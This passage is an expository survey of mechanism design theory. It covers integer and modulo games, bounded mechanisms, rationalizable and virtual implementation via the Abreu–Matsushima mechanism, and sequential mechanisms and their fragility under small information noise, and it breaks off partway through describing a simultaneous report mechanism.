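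Chatterji and colleagues propose a compromise, in which the designer ignores a mixed equilibrium if every agent finds it strictly worse than the outcome she wants. They change Jackson's example so that both agents prefer *c* to *d* in state 2, and they enlarge the modulo game. If each agent has 100 messages and picks among them with equal probability, the agents get *a* 1 per cent of the time, *b* 1 per cent of the time, and *d* otherwise. Both would then rather have *c*, unless they find *c* and *d* almost equally bad. The mechanism needs no payments, so the approach could suit voting or matching students to schools. But it relies on agents to avoid an equilibrium because it is bad for all of them, which the hunters in the stag hunt may fail to do.

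### Jackson's objection

Jackson's objection to integer games starts from why an equilibrium is a believable prediction. Each agent is choosing a best reply, so nobody has a reason to do anything else. If a combination of messages is not an equilibrium, somebody has a reason to change their message, and an economist can usually say where the agents might settle instead. In an integer game they can't settle anywhere, because every number loses to a higher one. Yet they still have to write something down, and the designer still has to carry out an outcome. If Alice writes 1,000 and Bob writes 1,001, they get oil, whether or not the designer wants it. The lack of an equilibrium is therefore no evidence that the agents will avoid outcomes the designer doesn't want.

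Jackson calls such devices "tail-chasing" constructions. His criticism applies to much of the field, since most proofs that a goal is achievable followed Maskin in using a contest with no pure-strategy equilibrium, considered only pure strategies, or did both.

Integer games are usually defended as proof devices. Chen and colleagues accept that they help to establish results for very general settings, and hope for more realistic mechanisms in narrower ones. The defence is partly right. Maskin's proof that no mechanism can implement a non-monotonic goal does not use an integer game, so Jackson's objection applies only to the other half of the theorem, which shows what designers can achieve.

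### Bounded mechanisms

Jackson's remedy was to restrict designers to bounded mechanisms. One strategy weakly dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. A mechanism is bounded if every dominated strategy is dominated by some undominated strategy. An integer game is not bounded, because each number is dominated by a higher one. Every finite mechanism is bounded, because a chain of strategies, each dominating the one before, must end.

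The restriction matters most when the designer assumes only that agents avoid dominated strategies. She then needs every combination of undominated strategies to give an acceptable outcome. Without boundedness, she can get rid of almost any behaviour by placing it in an endless chain. Suppose an agent can tell the truth or choose among lies numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with these payoffs:

| | Other agent plays Left | Other agent plays Right |
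|---|---|---|
| **Truth** | 1 | 0 |
| **Lie number *n*** | 0 | 10 − 1/*n* |

Each lie is dominated by the next, since both yield 0 against Left and the next yields slightly more against Right. Truth is the only undominated strategy, because only it yields a positive payoff against Left. But an agent who expects Right does better by lying, since even the first lie yields 9. A bounded mechanism cannot contain this chain, because no undominated strategy dominates the lies.

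Jackson found that if the designer may use any mechanism, and preferences meet a basic condition, she can implement every goal in undominated strategies. If she must use a bounded mechanism, she can implement a social choice function only if it is strategy-proof, meaning that reporting one's true preferences is a dominant strategy. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, dictatorships are often the only functions that qualify.

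Bounded mechanisms work better for goals with several acceptable outcomes. Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues (2019) show in *Implementation in undominated strategies by bounded mechanisms* that such mechanisms can implement the goal of accepting every Pareto optimal outcome.

The designer can also achieve more if she assumes that agents play a Nash equilibrium and avoid weakly dominated strategies. Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava (1990), in *Undominated Nash Implementation*, give conditions under which a bounded mechanism then works, and virtually all economic settings satisfy them. But for goals that are not Maskin monotonic, such results can fail when agents are slightly unsure of the state.

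### Rationalizable implementation

Another response to the problem changes the theory of play. Under rationalizable implementation, every combination of rationalizable strategies must give the desired outcome. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and Olivier Tercieux introduced this approach in 2011 and found that it requires a condition called strict Maskin monotonicity. If *f*(θ) ≠ *f*(θ′), there must be an agent *i* and an outcome *b*, possibly a lottery, such that

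> *u*ᵢ(*f*(θ), θ) > *u*ᵢ(*b*, θ) and *u*ᵢ(*b*, θ′) > *u*ᵢ(*f*(θ), θ′),

where *u*ᵢ is the agent's utility.

Ordinary Maskin monotonicity allows the test agent to be indifferent between *f*(θ) and *b* in state θ. This is harmless under Nash equilibrium, where the designer can rely on him to stay with the truth. But if he is indifferent, exposing a lie that nobody has told is also a best reply to the truth, so it is rationalizable and leads to *b* instead of *f*(θ). The strict version rules this out. The two versions are equivalent when agents are never indifferent between outcomes.

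Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux proved that strict monotonicity is also sufficient if the goal prescribes a different outcome in each state and never gives any agent their worst outcome. Xiong's *Rationalizable Implementation of Social Choice Functions* drops both conditions and gives an exact test for three or more agents.

The second condition matters because if an agent's rationalizable messages bring him his worst outcome, any other message is at least as good for him, so all his messages are rationalizable. The designer must therefore ignore him in that state. Xiong gives an example with four agents in which the designer should ignore the fourth agent in state 1, the third in state 2 and the second in state 3. Since she doesn't know the state, she has to work out from the reports whose report to ignore. Xiong's exact test, strict event monotonicity, accounts for this by making the repeated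 removal of strategies that are never best replies part of the condition on the goal.

Jackson's objection still applies to these results, because Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux also use infinite mechanisms. A message is rationalizable only if it is a best reply to some belief, so a contest without best replies can eliminate messages under rationalizability too. In a finite mechanism, the rationalizable strategies are those that survive iterated dominance, but the two sets can differ in an infinite one.

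For three decades, no one knew whether finite mechanisms could achieve anything worthwhile this way without payments. In 1995, Tilman Börgers showed that, without lotteries, finite mechanisms can achieve only dictatorial goals through iterated dominance. He assumed that agents have strict preferences, that they might share any ranking of the outcomes, and that the designer wants each outcome in some state. Xiong (2025), in *Börgers’s Open Question Resolved*, finds that lotteries make some other goals achievable when there are at least three outcomes, but not when there are two. A single round of deletion still allows only dictatorial goals. If a strategy gives an agent their favourite outcome for some choice by the others, no alternative is better in every case, so the strategy survives that round even when the designer wants a different outcome.

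### A finite mechanism with lotteries and payments

Payments allow a much more general result. Chen and colleagues prove that when the designer can use lotteries and payments, a finite mechanism can fully implement a social choice function in Nash equilibrium, including mixed equilibria, if and only if the function is Maskin monotonic. Every equilibrium gives exactly the desired outcome, and nobody pays anything in equilibrium. The theorem holds even for two agents.

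In their mechanism, each agent makes a personal report of their own preferences and a group report of everyone's preferences. The designer draws two agents at random, a reporter and a checker. The checker challenges the reporter if his personal report implies that he would gain by exposing the group report as false. He doesn't have to name a test outcome, because the designer has already chosen one for each possible report, in such a way that he cannot get a better one by lying about his preferences. The rules are:

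- If the two group reports agree on a possible state and the checker doesn't challenge, the designer carries out the outcome she wants in that state.
- If the reporter's group report matches no possible state, she uses special lotteries that depend on the two agents' personal reports.
- In all other cases, she uses these lotteries with a small probability. Otherwise the checker gets his test outcome if he has challenged, and if he hasn't, she follows the reporter's group report.

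The designer prepares one special lottery for each set of preferences an agent might have. The agent strictly prefers the lottery that matches his true preferences, so he does strictly better by reporting them honestly. Each lottery also carries a fine that makes it worse for everyone than the ordinary outcomes.

Payments keep the group reports consistent. If Alice's and Bob's group reports disagree about Alice's preferences, Alice pays a fine. Bob receives that fine if his claim about her preferences matches her personal report, and pays a fine too if it doesn't. Each fine is larger than anything an agent could gain from a change in the outcome.

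When everyone tells the truth, nobody can gain by deviating. A false group report leads to a fine, and a false personal report either changes nothing or triggers a challenge that leaves the agent worse off.

In any other equilibrium, pure or mixed, an agent has a strict reason to give an honest personal report if his messages leave some chance that the designer will use the special lotteries. When Alice's personal report is honest, everyone else must describe her honestly, because the fines make it profitable to match her report. Chen and colleagues use these two facts to show that in equilibrium all group reports must agree and nobody can challenge the shared report. A challenge would bring in the lotteries, which would make all the personal reports honest and therefore all the group reports true. An agent whose reports are honest would then have no grounds to challenge the true shared report.

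The only remaining danger is a shared lie that nobody challenges. If it led to the wrong outcome, Maskin monotonicity would guarantee that some agent, the test agent, could gain by reporting his own preferences honestly. In the quota example, suppose both workers claim in their group reports that an easy job is hard. Either can expose the lie by stating in his personal report that he finds the job easy. If the designer draws him as the checker, he will probably get the same deal as the dissenter in Maskin's mechanism, a quota of 8 with 2 more in pay.

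Fines alone would not be enough for this proof. Chen and colleagues also describe a simpler mechanism for three or more agents, in which agents report only the state and are fined when their reports disagree. It has no bad equilibria in pure strategies, but they warn that it resembles a modulo game and has unwanted mixed equilibria.

The theorem assumes complete information and a finite number of states. Agents must judge lotteries by expected utility, value each extra unit of money equally, and be able to pay the fines, which may be large. With three or more agents, the fines can be as small as the designer likes if lotteries without payments can serve as the test outcomes. This version uses a technique from Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima, who split each agent's report into many small parts.

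Small fines also solve Jackson's two-agent example if the agents value money in this way, because the designer can choose *c* when their reports disagree, and *c* is always among the worst outcomes for both.

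## Virtual implementation and the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism

The finite mechanism of Chen and colleagues produces exactly the outcome the designer wants, but only if her goal is Maskin monotonic. She can pursue almost any goal if she accepts a small chance of getting something else. Economists call this virtual implementation. A social choice function *f* is virtually implementable if, for every ε > 0, there is another function *y* such that:

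- some mechanism fully implements *y*, and
- in every state, the probabilities that *f* and *y* give to each outcome differ by less than ε.

Hitoshi Matsushima introduced the idea in 1988.

### Why a small chance of error removes monotonicity

Solomon used this approach when he gave every outcome at least a 1 per cent chance, which let him make Beth an offer that only the true mother would accept.

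The same step works for any lottery *x* that gives every outcome some chance. Suppose an agent judges lotteries by expected utility, is never indifferent among all outcomes, and has different preferences over lotteries in states θ and θ′. Then there are two lotteries *p* and *q* such that he prefers *p* in θ and *q* in θ′. Take a small number δ and form the lottery

> *x* + δ(*q* − *p*).

This moves a little probability from outcomes that are more likely under *p* to those that are more likely under *q*. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so the change makes the agent worse off in θ and better off in θ′. The new lottery is therefore a test alternative for *x*. If *x* gave some outcome zero probability, there might be no probability to move, so Solomon cannot make such an offer if he gives Anna the child with certainty.

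Abreu and Sen (1991), in *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*, showed that with three or more agents, every goal is virtually implementable under mild conditions, even if it allows several outcomes in a state. One of these conditions rules out complete agreement among the agents. With two agents, some goals cannot be virtually implemented.

Even without the monotonicity requirement, a designer who relied on an integer game would still face Jackson's objection. In *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, Abreu and Matsushima (1992) judged that the literature on Nash implementation was compromised by its use of integer games, and of modulo games whose mixed equilibria it ignored. They built a finite mechanism that uses neither kind of game.

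### How the mechanism works

The manager in the earlier example wants a high quota if a job is easy and a low one if it is hard. She now has three workers, who all know which it is. In this case the job is easy, and the low quota would be worth 100 more to each worker than the high one, so all three would like to claim that the job is hard.

Each worker makes one report about himself and 101 reports about the job, all at the same time and without seeing what the others write. The rules are:

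- **Own preferences.** In his first report, each worker says whether he personally finds the job easy or hard. With probability 5 per cent, the manager ignores all the later reports and gives each worker a side deal that matches his first report, such as extra work for extra pay if he finds the job easy. A deal that doesn't match his true preferences costs him 30.
- **Slices.** The other 101 reports each say whether the job is easy or hard. With the remaining 95 per cent probability, the manager draws a number from 1 to 101 and looks only at the reports with that number. If all the workers, or all but one, agree, she sets the quota that fits their report.
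- **The fine.** The workers' first reports, taken together, serve as a reference. A worker pays 1 if he departs from the reference in some slice and no other worker has departed from it in an earlier slice.

With more than two possible states, three reports might all differ, and the designer then chooses an outcome she has fixed in advance.

If all three workers claim in every report that the job is hard, they get the low quota with probability 95 per cent, which is worth 95 to each of them, and each pays a fine of 1. This is much better than telling the truth. But any one of them could do better by telling the truth in slice 1 and lying in the rest. The other two would outvote him in slice 1, so the quota would stay low, and he would avoid the fine because they lied earlier than he did. If all three reason this way, they will all tell the truth in slice 1. Slice 2 then becomes the earliest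 place to lie, so each worker wants to tell the truth there too.

### Removing the lies one slice at a time

Iterated dominance turns this into a proof. The first round removes false first reports. A worker's first report affects only his side deal and the fines. Lying costs him 1.50 (5 per cent of 30) and can save him at most the fine of 1, so he does better to report his preferences honestly, whatever anyone else does. Every first report is therefore honest, which makes the reference true.

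The second round removes lies in slice 1. Take a worker who plans to lie there, which means he is sure to pay the fine. There are three possibilities:

- He thinks another worker may lie in slice 1. If that happens, telling the truth there saves him the fine of 1. It costs him at most 100/101, or about 0.99, because that is the most a single slice can be worth. If it doesn't happen, the other two agree and his report makes no difference to the quota.
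- He thinks the others will be truthful in slice 1 but may lie later, say from slice 7. He can then tell the truth in slices 1 to 6 at no cost, since the others would have outvoted him anyway. In slice 7 he faces the same choice as before, and again the truth is better.
- He thinks the others will never lie. His own lies then change nothing except that he pays the fine, so he should tell the truth throughout.

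Lying in slice 1 is therefore never a best reply, whatever he believes about the others. In a finite game, a strategy that is never a best reply is strictly dominated, either by another strategy or by a random mixture of several.

The third round repeats the argument for slice 2, now that everyone is truthful in slice 1. Each further round removes lies from one more slice. After 102 rounds, one for the first reports and 101 for the slices, only truthful reports remain. Nobody pays the fine, so it is an off-path penalty.

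Let *G* be the most that an agent could gain from lying in all the slices, *F* the fine and *K* the number of slices. The proof requires each slice to be worth less than the fine:

> *G*/*K* < *F*, or equivalently *K* > *G*/*F*.

With a gain of 100 and a fine of 1, the manager needs more than 100 slices. She can make the fine as small as she likes by adding slices, but the workers must then reason through about one round per slice.

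Coming closer to the goal also requires more slices. If the manager cuts the chance of the side deals from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, an honest first report is worth only 0.15. The fine must be smaller than that, or workers might lie in their first reports to avoid it. If she sets it at 0.10, she needs more than 1,000 slices.

### What Abreu and Matsushima proved

The general theorem covers any social choice function that depends on the agents' preferences, if there are three or more agents, finitely many possible combinations of preferences, and complete information. Abreu and Matsushima describe their other conditions as very weak, and the example illustrates two of them. No agent may be indifferent among all outcomes, because no side deal could give such an agent a strict reason to be honest. The designer must also be able to punish one agent without hurting the others.

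The third agent matters because his presence prevents a lone liar from changing the outcome. With only two agents, one who lies alone in every slice might move the outcome in his favour 101 times, and his total gain could easily exceed a single fine.

When iterated strict dominance leaves one strategy for each agent, those strategies form the only Nash equilibrium, even when mixed strategies are allowed. The mechanism therefore uniquely implements a goal very close to the designer's. It is also finite, and so bounded in Jackson's sense. Jain and Lombardi (2018) modify it for goals that accept several outcomes in a state, and their mechanism is also finite.

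*Exact Implementation* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1994) removed the remaining chance of error. With three or more agents, a designer who can use lotteries and impose arbitrarily small fines can implement any social choice function exactly. The mechanism relies on a weaker form of dominance, removing strategies that are never better than another and sometimes worse, while the 1992 mechanism removes only strategies that are always worse. Iterated strict dominance could not exactly implement every social choice function, because it would also give full implementation in Nash equilibrium, which is possible only for monotonic functions.

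The order in which weakly dominated strategies are removed can affect the result in some games, though not in this mechanism. But Chen and colleagues note that the 1994 result is as vulnerable to small doubts about the state as undominated Nash implementation is.

### The Glazer–Rosenthal objection

Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal doubted that people would follow such a long chain of reasoning. Their *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms* (1992) illustrates the doubt with a game in which two players each choose red or blue:

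| | Second plays red | Second plays blue |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays red** | 480, 480 | 0, 0 |
| **First plays blue** | 0, 0 | 240, 240 |

Red with red and blue with blue are both equilibria, but almost anyone would expect the players to choose red. Suppose a designer wants blue. In the mechanism described by Sefton and Yavaş (1996) in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, each player submits a list of *T* choices, and the designer compares the two lists position by position. Each player receives 480/*T* for every match on red and 240/*T* for every match on blue. The player whose first red comes earlier in the list pays a fine, and both pay if their first reds are at the same position. The mechanism doesn't need first reports because the designer already knows what she wants. Two players are enough because nobody gains by playing red alone.

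If the fine exceeds 480/*T*, only a list of all blues survives iterated dominance. With *T* = 100 positions, a red match is worth 4.80, so a fine of 5 is enough. The players then get 240 each, although they could have got 475 each by playing red throughout and paying the fine.

The incentive at each step is tiny. Against an opponent who plays only red, a player who starts with one blue loses 4.80 and saves 5, a gain of 0.20. But playing the predicted strategy, all blue, is dangerous if the opponent doesn't do the same. If the opponent plays three blues and then switches to red, the best reply is four blues and then red, which pays 468, while all blue pays 7.20. A player who has followed the whole argument should therefore play all blue only if he is confident that the other player has followed it too, and expects the same of him, and so on through about a hundred levels.

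Glazer and Rosenthal suspected that players "would abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point", meaning the equilibrium that stands out to both of them. Abreu and Matsushima's *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal* (1992) defends iterated dominance as an accepted part of decision theory. Critics of iterated dominance had pointed to paradoxes about common knowledge of rationality, which arise in games with several moves, where a player may see an opponent do something no rational player would do and must then decide what to believe about him. In the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism everyone moves at once, so nobody sees such a move. Abreu and Matsushima also said their "gut instinct" was that the mechanism would not do badly in an experiment.

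The reply answers the logical complaint. The argument for blue contains no contradiction, and two players who both play red throughout are each passing up a gain. But the reply doesn't show that real players will reason through a hundred rounds, or trust each other to do so. Glazer and Rosenthal's example doesn't disprove the theorem, but it shows how much the theorem assumes about players' reasoning, and that a tiny fine works only if that assumption holds. A designer who doubts the assumption can raise the fine and use fewer slices, but must then threaten people with larger penalties.

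Sefton and Yavaş observe that the two sides really disagreed about how people would behave in a controlled experiment. When Katok, Sefton and Yavaş (2001) ran one, subjects applied only a limited number of rounds of iterated dominance.

The example is also unusual because its designer is trying to steer the players away from an outcome that is better for both. Neither side disputed that the mechanism could secure a better but riskier equilibrium. In the stag hunt, a designer who splits the hunt into 100 slices could make stag the only rationalizable choice with a fine of 0.04 on whoever chooses hare earliest. Without slices, the fine would have to exceed 3. The chain of reasoning is as long as in the red and blue game, but it leads to the outcome the hunters prefer.

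Designers can sometimes make the reasoning easier. In Maskin's energy mechanism, the reasoning starts with Bob in one state and Alice in the other, while in the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism it follows the same order in every state, from the first reports to slice 1, slice 2 and so on. Glazer and Rubinstein (1996), in *An Extensive Game as a Guide for Solving a Normal Game*, prove that whenever one order works in every state, some game with sequential moves leads to the same outcomes. They argue that the sequential game may be simpler for the players because its rules show them where to begin. For agents with private information, Arya, Glover and Young (1995), in *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms*, find conditions under which two rounds of reasoning are enough, however close the approximation.

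### Can the designer do without payments?

Abreu and Matsushima's 1992 theorem doesn't require money. The designer can instead punish an agent by slightly raising the chance of an outcome he dislikes, but the other agents must not mind this. In the workers' example, a worker who lies in slice 1 protects everyone who lies later from the fine, so he might lie early if he disliked seeing his colleagues punished.

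In *A New Necessary Condition for Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, Kunimoto and Serrano (2010) examine this requirement for agents with private information. Existing proofs assumed that for each agent there are two lotteries that all the others rank in the opposite order, or at least not in the same order. Kunimoto and Serrano regard such assumptions as effectively allowing payments in money. They show that designers can't simply drop these assumptions, which had looked like technical conveniences because the proofs use them only for tiny punishments. They credit Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris with a similar result for virtual implementation under complete information.

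The difficulty arises when agents have identical preferences. Suppose the three workers agree about everything, always prefer the low quota, and neither pay nor receive money. If a finite mechanism almost always gives the low quota when the job is hard, then some combination of messages almost always produces it, and the workers can send those messages when the job is easy too. Each message in the combination they all like best is a best reply to the others, because no worker can get a better outcome by changing his message. No round of elimination can therefore remove these messages, and the manager cannot get the high quota when the job is easy, even approximately.

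This argument fails if the designer can impose a fine that only one worker pays, because the workers then no longer have identical preferences over all possible outcomes. Conflicts of interest can have the same effect without money. For example, two people who want the same house rank some lotteries in opposite ways. The designer's problem is hardest when agents have no money at stake and want the same thing, and such agents are also the most likely to agree on a lie.

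### Carrying out an unwanted outcome

Virtual implementation also requires the designer to sometimes choose an outcome she knows is wrong. In the workers' example, all the reports are truthful, so the manager knows the state by the time she makes her draw. Yet 5 per cent of the time she must hand out the side deals, even though she would rather set the right quota. If the workers expect her to skip the side deals, their first reports affect only the fines, and the first round of elimination fails. The later rounds then lack the truthful first reports they depend on.

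The difficulty of keeping such a promise depends on the unwanted outcomes. An energy authority might well accept a 1 per cent chance of building a coal plant. Solomon would have to be willing to kill the child if the lottery came out that way, even after both women had told him who the mother was. Making the bad outcomes less likely would not solve the problem alone, because the designer would still have to carry them out if the lottery selected them, and she would need more slices.

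She could hand the draw to someone with no interest in the result, or sign a contract that a court would enforce, if the court could check the draw. The exact mechanisms avoid this problem because, if everyone plays as predicted, the designer never has to choose an outcome she doesn't want. She still has to convince agents that she would impose the penalties.

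## Sequential mechanisms and small doubts about what others know

Abreu and Matsushima's exact mechanism needs at least three agents, who may have to reason through hundreds of steps. If agents take turns and see one another's moves, two agents are often enough, and they need to think only three moves ahead. The solution concept is then subgame-perfect equilibrium, as in the sequential stag hunt. Each agent's plan must be a best reply at every point in the game, even at points that play never reaches. In a short game, we can find this equilibrium by solving the last move first and working backward.

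### Testing a claim with a counter-offer

Suppose a buyer and a seller agree to trade an item. Both will learn its quality, but no court can verify it. The item is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low, and they want him to pay exactly what it is worth. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, use this example, due to Oliver Hart and John Moore, to explain the mechanism that Moore and Repullo introduced in 1988:

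1. The buyer says "high" or "low". If he says "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he says "low", the seller can accept this, in which case he pays 10 and the game ends, or challenge him.
3. If she challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may buy the item for 6. If he accepts, the seller gets the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, she pays a fine of 9 too, both fines go to a third party, and a coin toss decides who gets the item.

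The table shows what each choice yields if later moves are best replies. The first two rows leave out the buyer's fine, which he pays either way.

| | Item worth 14 | Item worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer accepts the counter-offer** | 8 | 4 |
| **Buyer refuses it** | 7 | 5 |
| **Seller challenges "low"** | 15 | −4 |
| **Seller accepts "low"** | 10 | 10 |
| **Buyer says "low"** | −1 | 0 |
| **Buyer says "high"** | 0 | −4 |

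The price must be between 5 and 7 so that a buyer who has lied about a good item accepts the counter-offer and an honest buyer refuses it. The seller then gains by challenging a lie and loses by challenging the truth, so the buyer tells the truth. Nobody pays a fine, and there is no other subgame-perfect equilibrium.

No mechanism could achieve this goal in Nash equilibrium, because the goal isn't Maskin monotonic. When the item's value rises from 10 to 14, buying it for 10 doesn't fall in anyone's ranking, yet the desired price changes. The mechanism above has a bad Nash equilibrium, in which the buyer of a good item says "low" and plans to refuse the counter-offer, so the seller stays silent. Subgame perfection rules this equilibrium out because a buyer faced with the counter-offer would accept it and get 8 rather than refuse and get 7.

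The same trick works for almost any goal. Maskin monotonicity requires someone's ranking of the desired outcome itself to change between the two states. The counter-offer only requires someone to rank some pair of outcomes differently, and here the designer wants neither of them. Moore and Repullo show that when there is money, or another divisible good that everyone wants, three or more agents can implement any social choice function this way. Two agents can too if the designer can waste enough of the good. The mechanisms need at most three stages, though Moore and Repullo admit that the general ones are far from simple.

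Monotonicity can rule out ordinary goals. Suppose a town builds a bridge and wants each household to contribute according to how much it values the bridge. If one household comes to value it a hundred times more, monotonicity forbids charging that household more.

### Solomon's problem in two moves

Sequential moves can also solve Solomon's problem, which Glazer and Ma (1989) treat in *Efficient allocation of a prize* as the problem of giving a prize to whoever values it most. Suppose again that a true mother would pay 100 for the child and an impostor 40. Solomon first asks Anna whether the child is hers. If she says no, Beth gets the child. If she says yes, Beth can either agree, which gives Anna the child, or take the child and pay 70, in which case Anna pays a small fine.

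If Anna is the mother, Beth won't pay 70 for a child she values at 40, so Anna safely claims the child. If Beth is the mother, she would pay, so Anna gives up her claim to avoid the fine. In both cases the mother gets the child without paying.

Solomon does need to know a price that only the mother would pay. *A General Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma* (Perry and Reny, 1999) weakened the requirements on what the agents know. Its mechanism works if it is common knowledge that the agent who values the prize most knows that he does.

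Gans and Holden (2022), in *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes*, do without the price and use only the order in which the claimants rank the outcomes. Their mechanism includes a threat to take the child from both women, and relies on the true mother's preferences about who else might get it. They returned to the problem in *An ordinal solution to King Solomon's dilemma* (2025). One application is to blockchains, where pending transactions are public and an impostor can claim a payment that someone else has earned. The threat may be more credible there than in Solomon's court, because a program can cancel a payment automatically.

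### Contracts that no court can check

The buyer and seller illustrate a long-running debate about contracts. Suppose the seller can spend 3 to raise the item's value from 10 to 14. The investment is worthwhile, but if the two later bargain and split the value equally, her price rises only from 5 to 7, so she won't invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that because contracts can't depend on facts that courts can't verify, it matters who owns the assets. An owner can take an asset elsewhere if bargaining fails, which protects her investment.

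The Moore–Repullo mechanism is a problem for this argument. Even if a court cannot judge quality, it can check what the buyer said and whether the seller challenged him. A contract that contains the mechanism therefore makes the price depend on quality, and the seller gains 4 from an investment that costs her 3. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole used a three-stage mechanism of this kind in 1999 to argue that unverifiable facts need not limit contracts.

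Renegotiation can undo this. Suppose the buyer has lied about a good item, the seller has challenged him, and he refuses the counter-offer. Each then has a fine to pay and a 50% chance of ending up with the item, which is worth 14, so each expects −2. Both would prefer to cancel the fines, which would save them 18 in total. If they split the saving equally, each ends up with 7. The buyer now gets 7 from refusing the counter-offer and −1 from accepting it, so he refuses. The seller gets 7 from challenging him and 10 from staying silent, so she stays silent and the lie succeeds. The third party could refuse to give up the fines, but the seller or the buyer might make a private deal with him in advance.

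### When a challenge no longer proves a lie

Even without renegotiation, the mechanism depends on the buyer and seller both knowing the quality for certain. Aghion and colleagues examine what happens if each instead sees a signal that is almost always right. Suppose the two qualities are equally likely, the seller's signal is wrong about 1 per cent of the time, and the buyer's is wrong once in 10,000. If the signals disagree, the buyer's is almost certainly correct.

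Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the buyer always told the truth. Now suppose both he and the seller get high signals, but he says "low". Since she expects him to be honest, she concludes that his signal was low, and she trusts his signal more than her own. She puts the odds at about 200 to 1 that the item is worth only 10, so she expects him to refuse the counter-offer and doesn't challenge him. The buyer pays 10 for an item worth 14. He therefore prefers to lie, so this can't be an equilibrium. Better signals don't help, because the odds in favour of the buyer's signal grow as errors become rarer.

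The buyer and seller also cannot come close to honest play by randomising. If the seller almost always challenged lies, a buyer with a high signal would strictly prefer to tell the truth, and the seller would then have no reason to challenge. There may still be equilibria in which the price is usually right, but the seller must leave a good share of lies unchallenged.

A worse problem appears if the noise is slightly different, so that when the signals disagree, the low one is probably right. There is then an equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges him. If she did, he would take her unexpected challenge as a sign that she had seen a low signal, and conclude that the item was worth only 10. He would then refuse the counter-offer, because refusing would cost him 4 and accepting would cost him 5. The seller expects him to refuse, so she stays silent.

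This is a sequential equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection to players with private information. At every point in the game, each player must hold a belief and play a best reply given that belief. After an unexpected move, the belief must be consistent with some assumption about how likely different mistakes are, where all mistakes are rare. Here the assumption is that a seller with a low signal is far more likely than other sellers to challenge by mistake. When the quality is common knowledge, no such assumption can change the buyer's belief about quality, because he already knows it.

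### Why every non-monotonic goal is at risk

The main theorem of Aghion and colleagues extends this to any sequential mechanism with finitely many strategies. If the mechanism implements a goal that isn't Maskin monotonic, then some arbitrarily small noise gives it a sequential equilibrium whose outcome stays wrong as the noise shrinks to zero.

The proof builds on Maskin's. If *f* is not monotonic, there are states θ′ and θ″ such that *f*(θ′) falls in nobody's ranking when the state changes from θ′ to θ″, yet *f*(θ″) is different. In θ′, the mechanism has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives *f*(θ′). By Maskin's argument, the same strategies are a Nash equilibrium in θ″, where they give the wrong outcome. They can't be subgame perfect there, so at some point that play never reaches, some player plans a move that would be right in θ′ but a mistake in θ″. Once there is noise, a player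 who unexpectedly reaches that point can conclude that the state is θ′, which makes the move a best reply.

With the mild noise in the theorem, everyone remains almost certain of the state, almost certain that the others are almost certain, and so on. The noise doesn't change anyone's preferences or make anyone value honesty for its own sake.

Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely had found a similar weakness in 2003, in mechanisms that rely on agents to avoid weakly dominated strategies. If the goal isn't Maskin monotonic, small noise can create a bad Nash equilibrium in which nobody plays a dominated strategy. Neither theorem implies the other, since such an equilibrium need not be sequential, and a sequential equilibrium may use dominated strategies. But both show that Maskin monotonicity, which stricter solution concepts seemed to have made unnecessary, is needed again once there is small noise.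 In many settings, a finite mechanism can implement a Maskin monotonic goal in Nash equilibrium, and it keeps working under small noise if each agent would do strictly worse by deviating alone from the good equilibrium.

To draw a lesson for the debate about ownership, Aghion and colleagues study a seller whose investment makes high quality more likely, but only the buyer learns the quality. If the seller can sell elsewhere at the low value, a mechanism can achieve nearly efficient investment. Without this outside option, no mechanism does as well.

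### Agents who know their own preferences

The bad equilibrium above depends on the buyer revising his own valuation of the item in response to the seller's behaviour. Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, a Bank of England working paper, argue that people are usually surer of their own preferences than anyone else is. They allow noise only in what each player knows about the other, and prove that any mechanism in which two players each move once, in turn, still works under such noise.

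A firm offers a worker a wage of 5 or 9, which he accepts or declines. Hiring him is worth 12 to the firm, and he could earn either 4 or 8 elsewhere. If both know his outside wage, the firm offers 5 to a worker who could earn 4 and 9 to one who could earn 8. The goal of hiring each worker at these wages isn't monotonic, since every worker likes 9 best. If instead only the worker knows his outside wage, and the firm is 99 per cent sure that it is 4, offering 5 earns the firm 6.93 on average and offering 9 earns it 3, so it still offers 5.

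If the firm knows the worker's alternative but the worker is unsure of it, a bad equilibrium appears. A worker who gets an unexpected offer of 5 may take it as a sign that he could earn 8 elsewhere, and decline. The firm therefore offers everyone 9. This could happen if the firm knows the market better than the worker does, but Eccles and Wegner consider that less common.

Their result doesn't rule out bad equilibria in the three-stage mechanism of Moore and Repullo. Suppose our buyer knows exactly what the item is worth and only the seller is in doubt. There is a bad equilibrium in which the buyer says "high" whatever the item is worth, because the seller would treat "low" as a lie and challenge it. If the item is worth 10, the buyer pays 14 and loses 4. If he says "low" instead, he pays the fine, refuses the counter-offer and also loses 4, so he gains nothing by telling the truth.

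The same game also has a much better equilibrium. In it, if the seller's signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a buyer with a good item lies in about 3 per cent of cases, and a seller with a high signal challenges about four in five claims of "low". The price is nearly always right, but the designer can't be sure that the players will play this equilibrium.

### Reporting at the same time

In both of the failures with a well-informed buyer, the seller hears his claim before she acts, and interprets it through her beliefs about his honesty. The simultaneous report mechanism of Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, removes this step by having the agents report before they have heard each other. A version for the buyer and seller could work as follows:

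1. Both report "high" or "low" at the same time. If they agree, the buyer pays the reported value.
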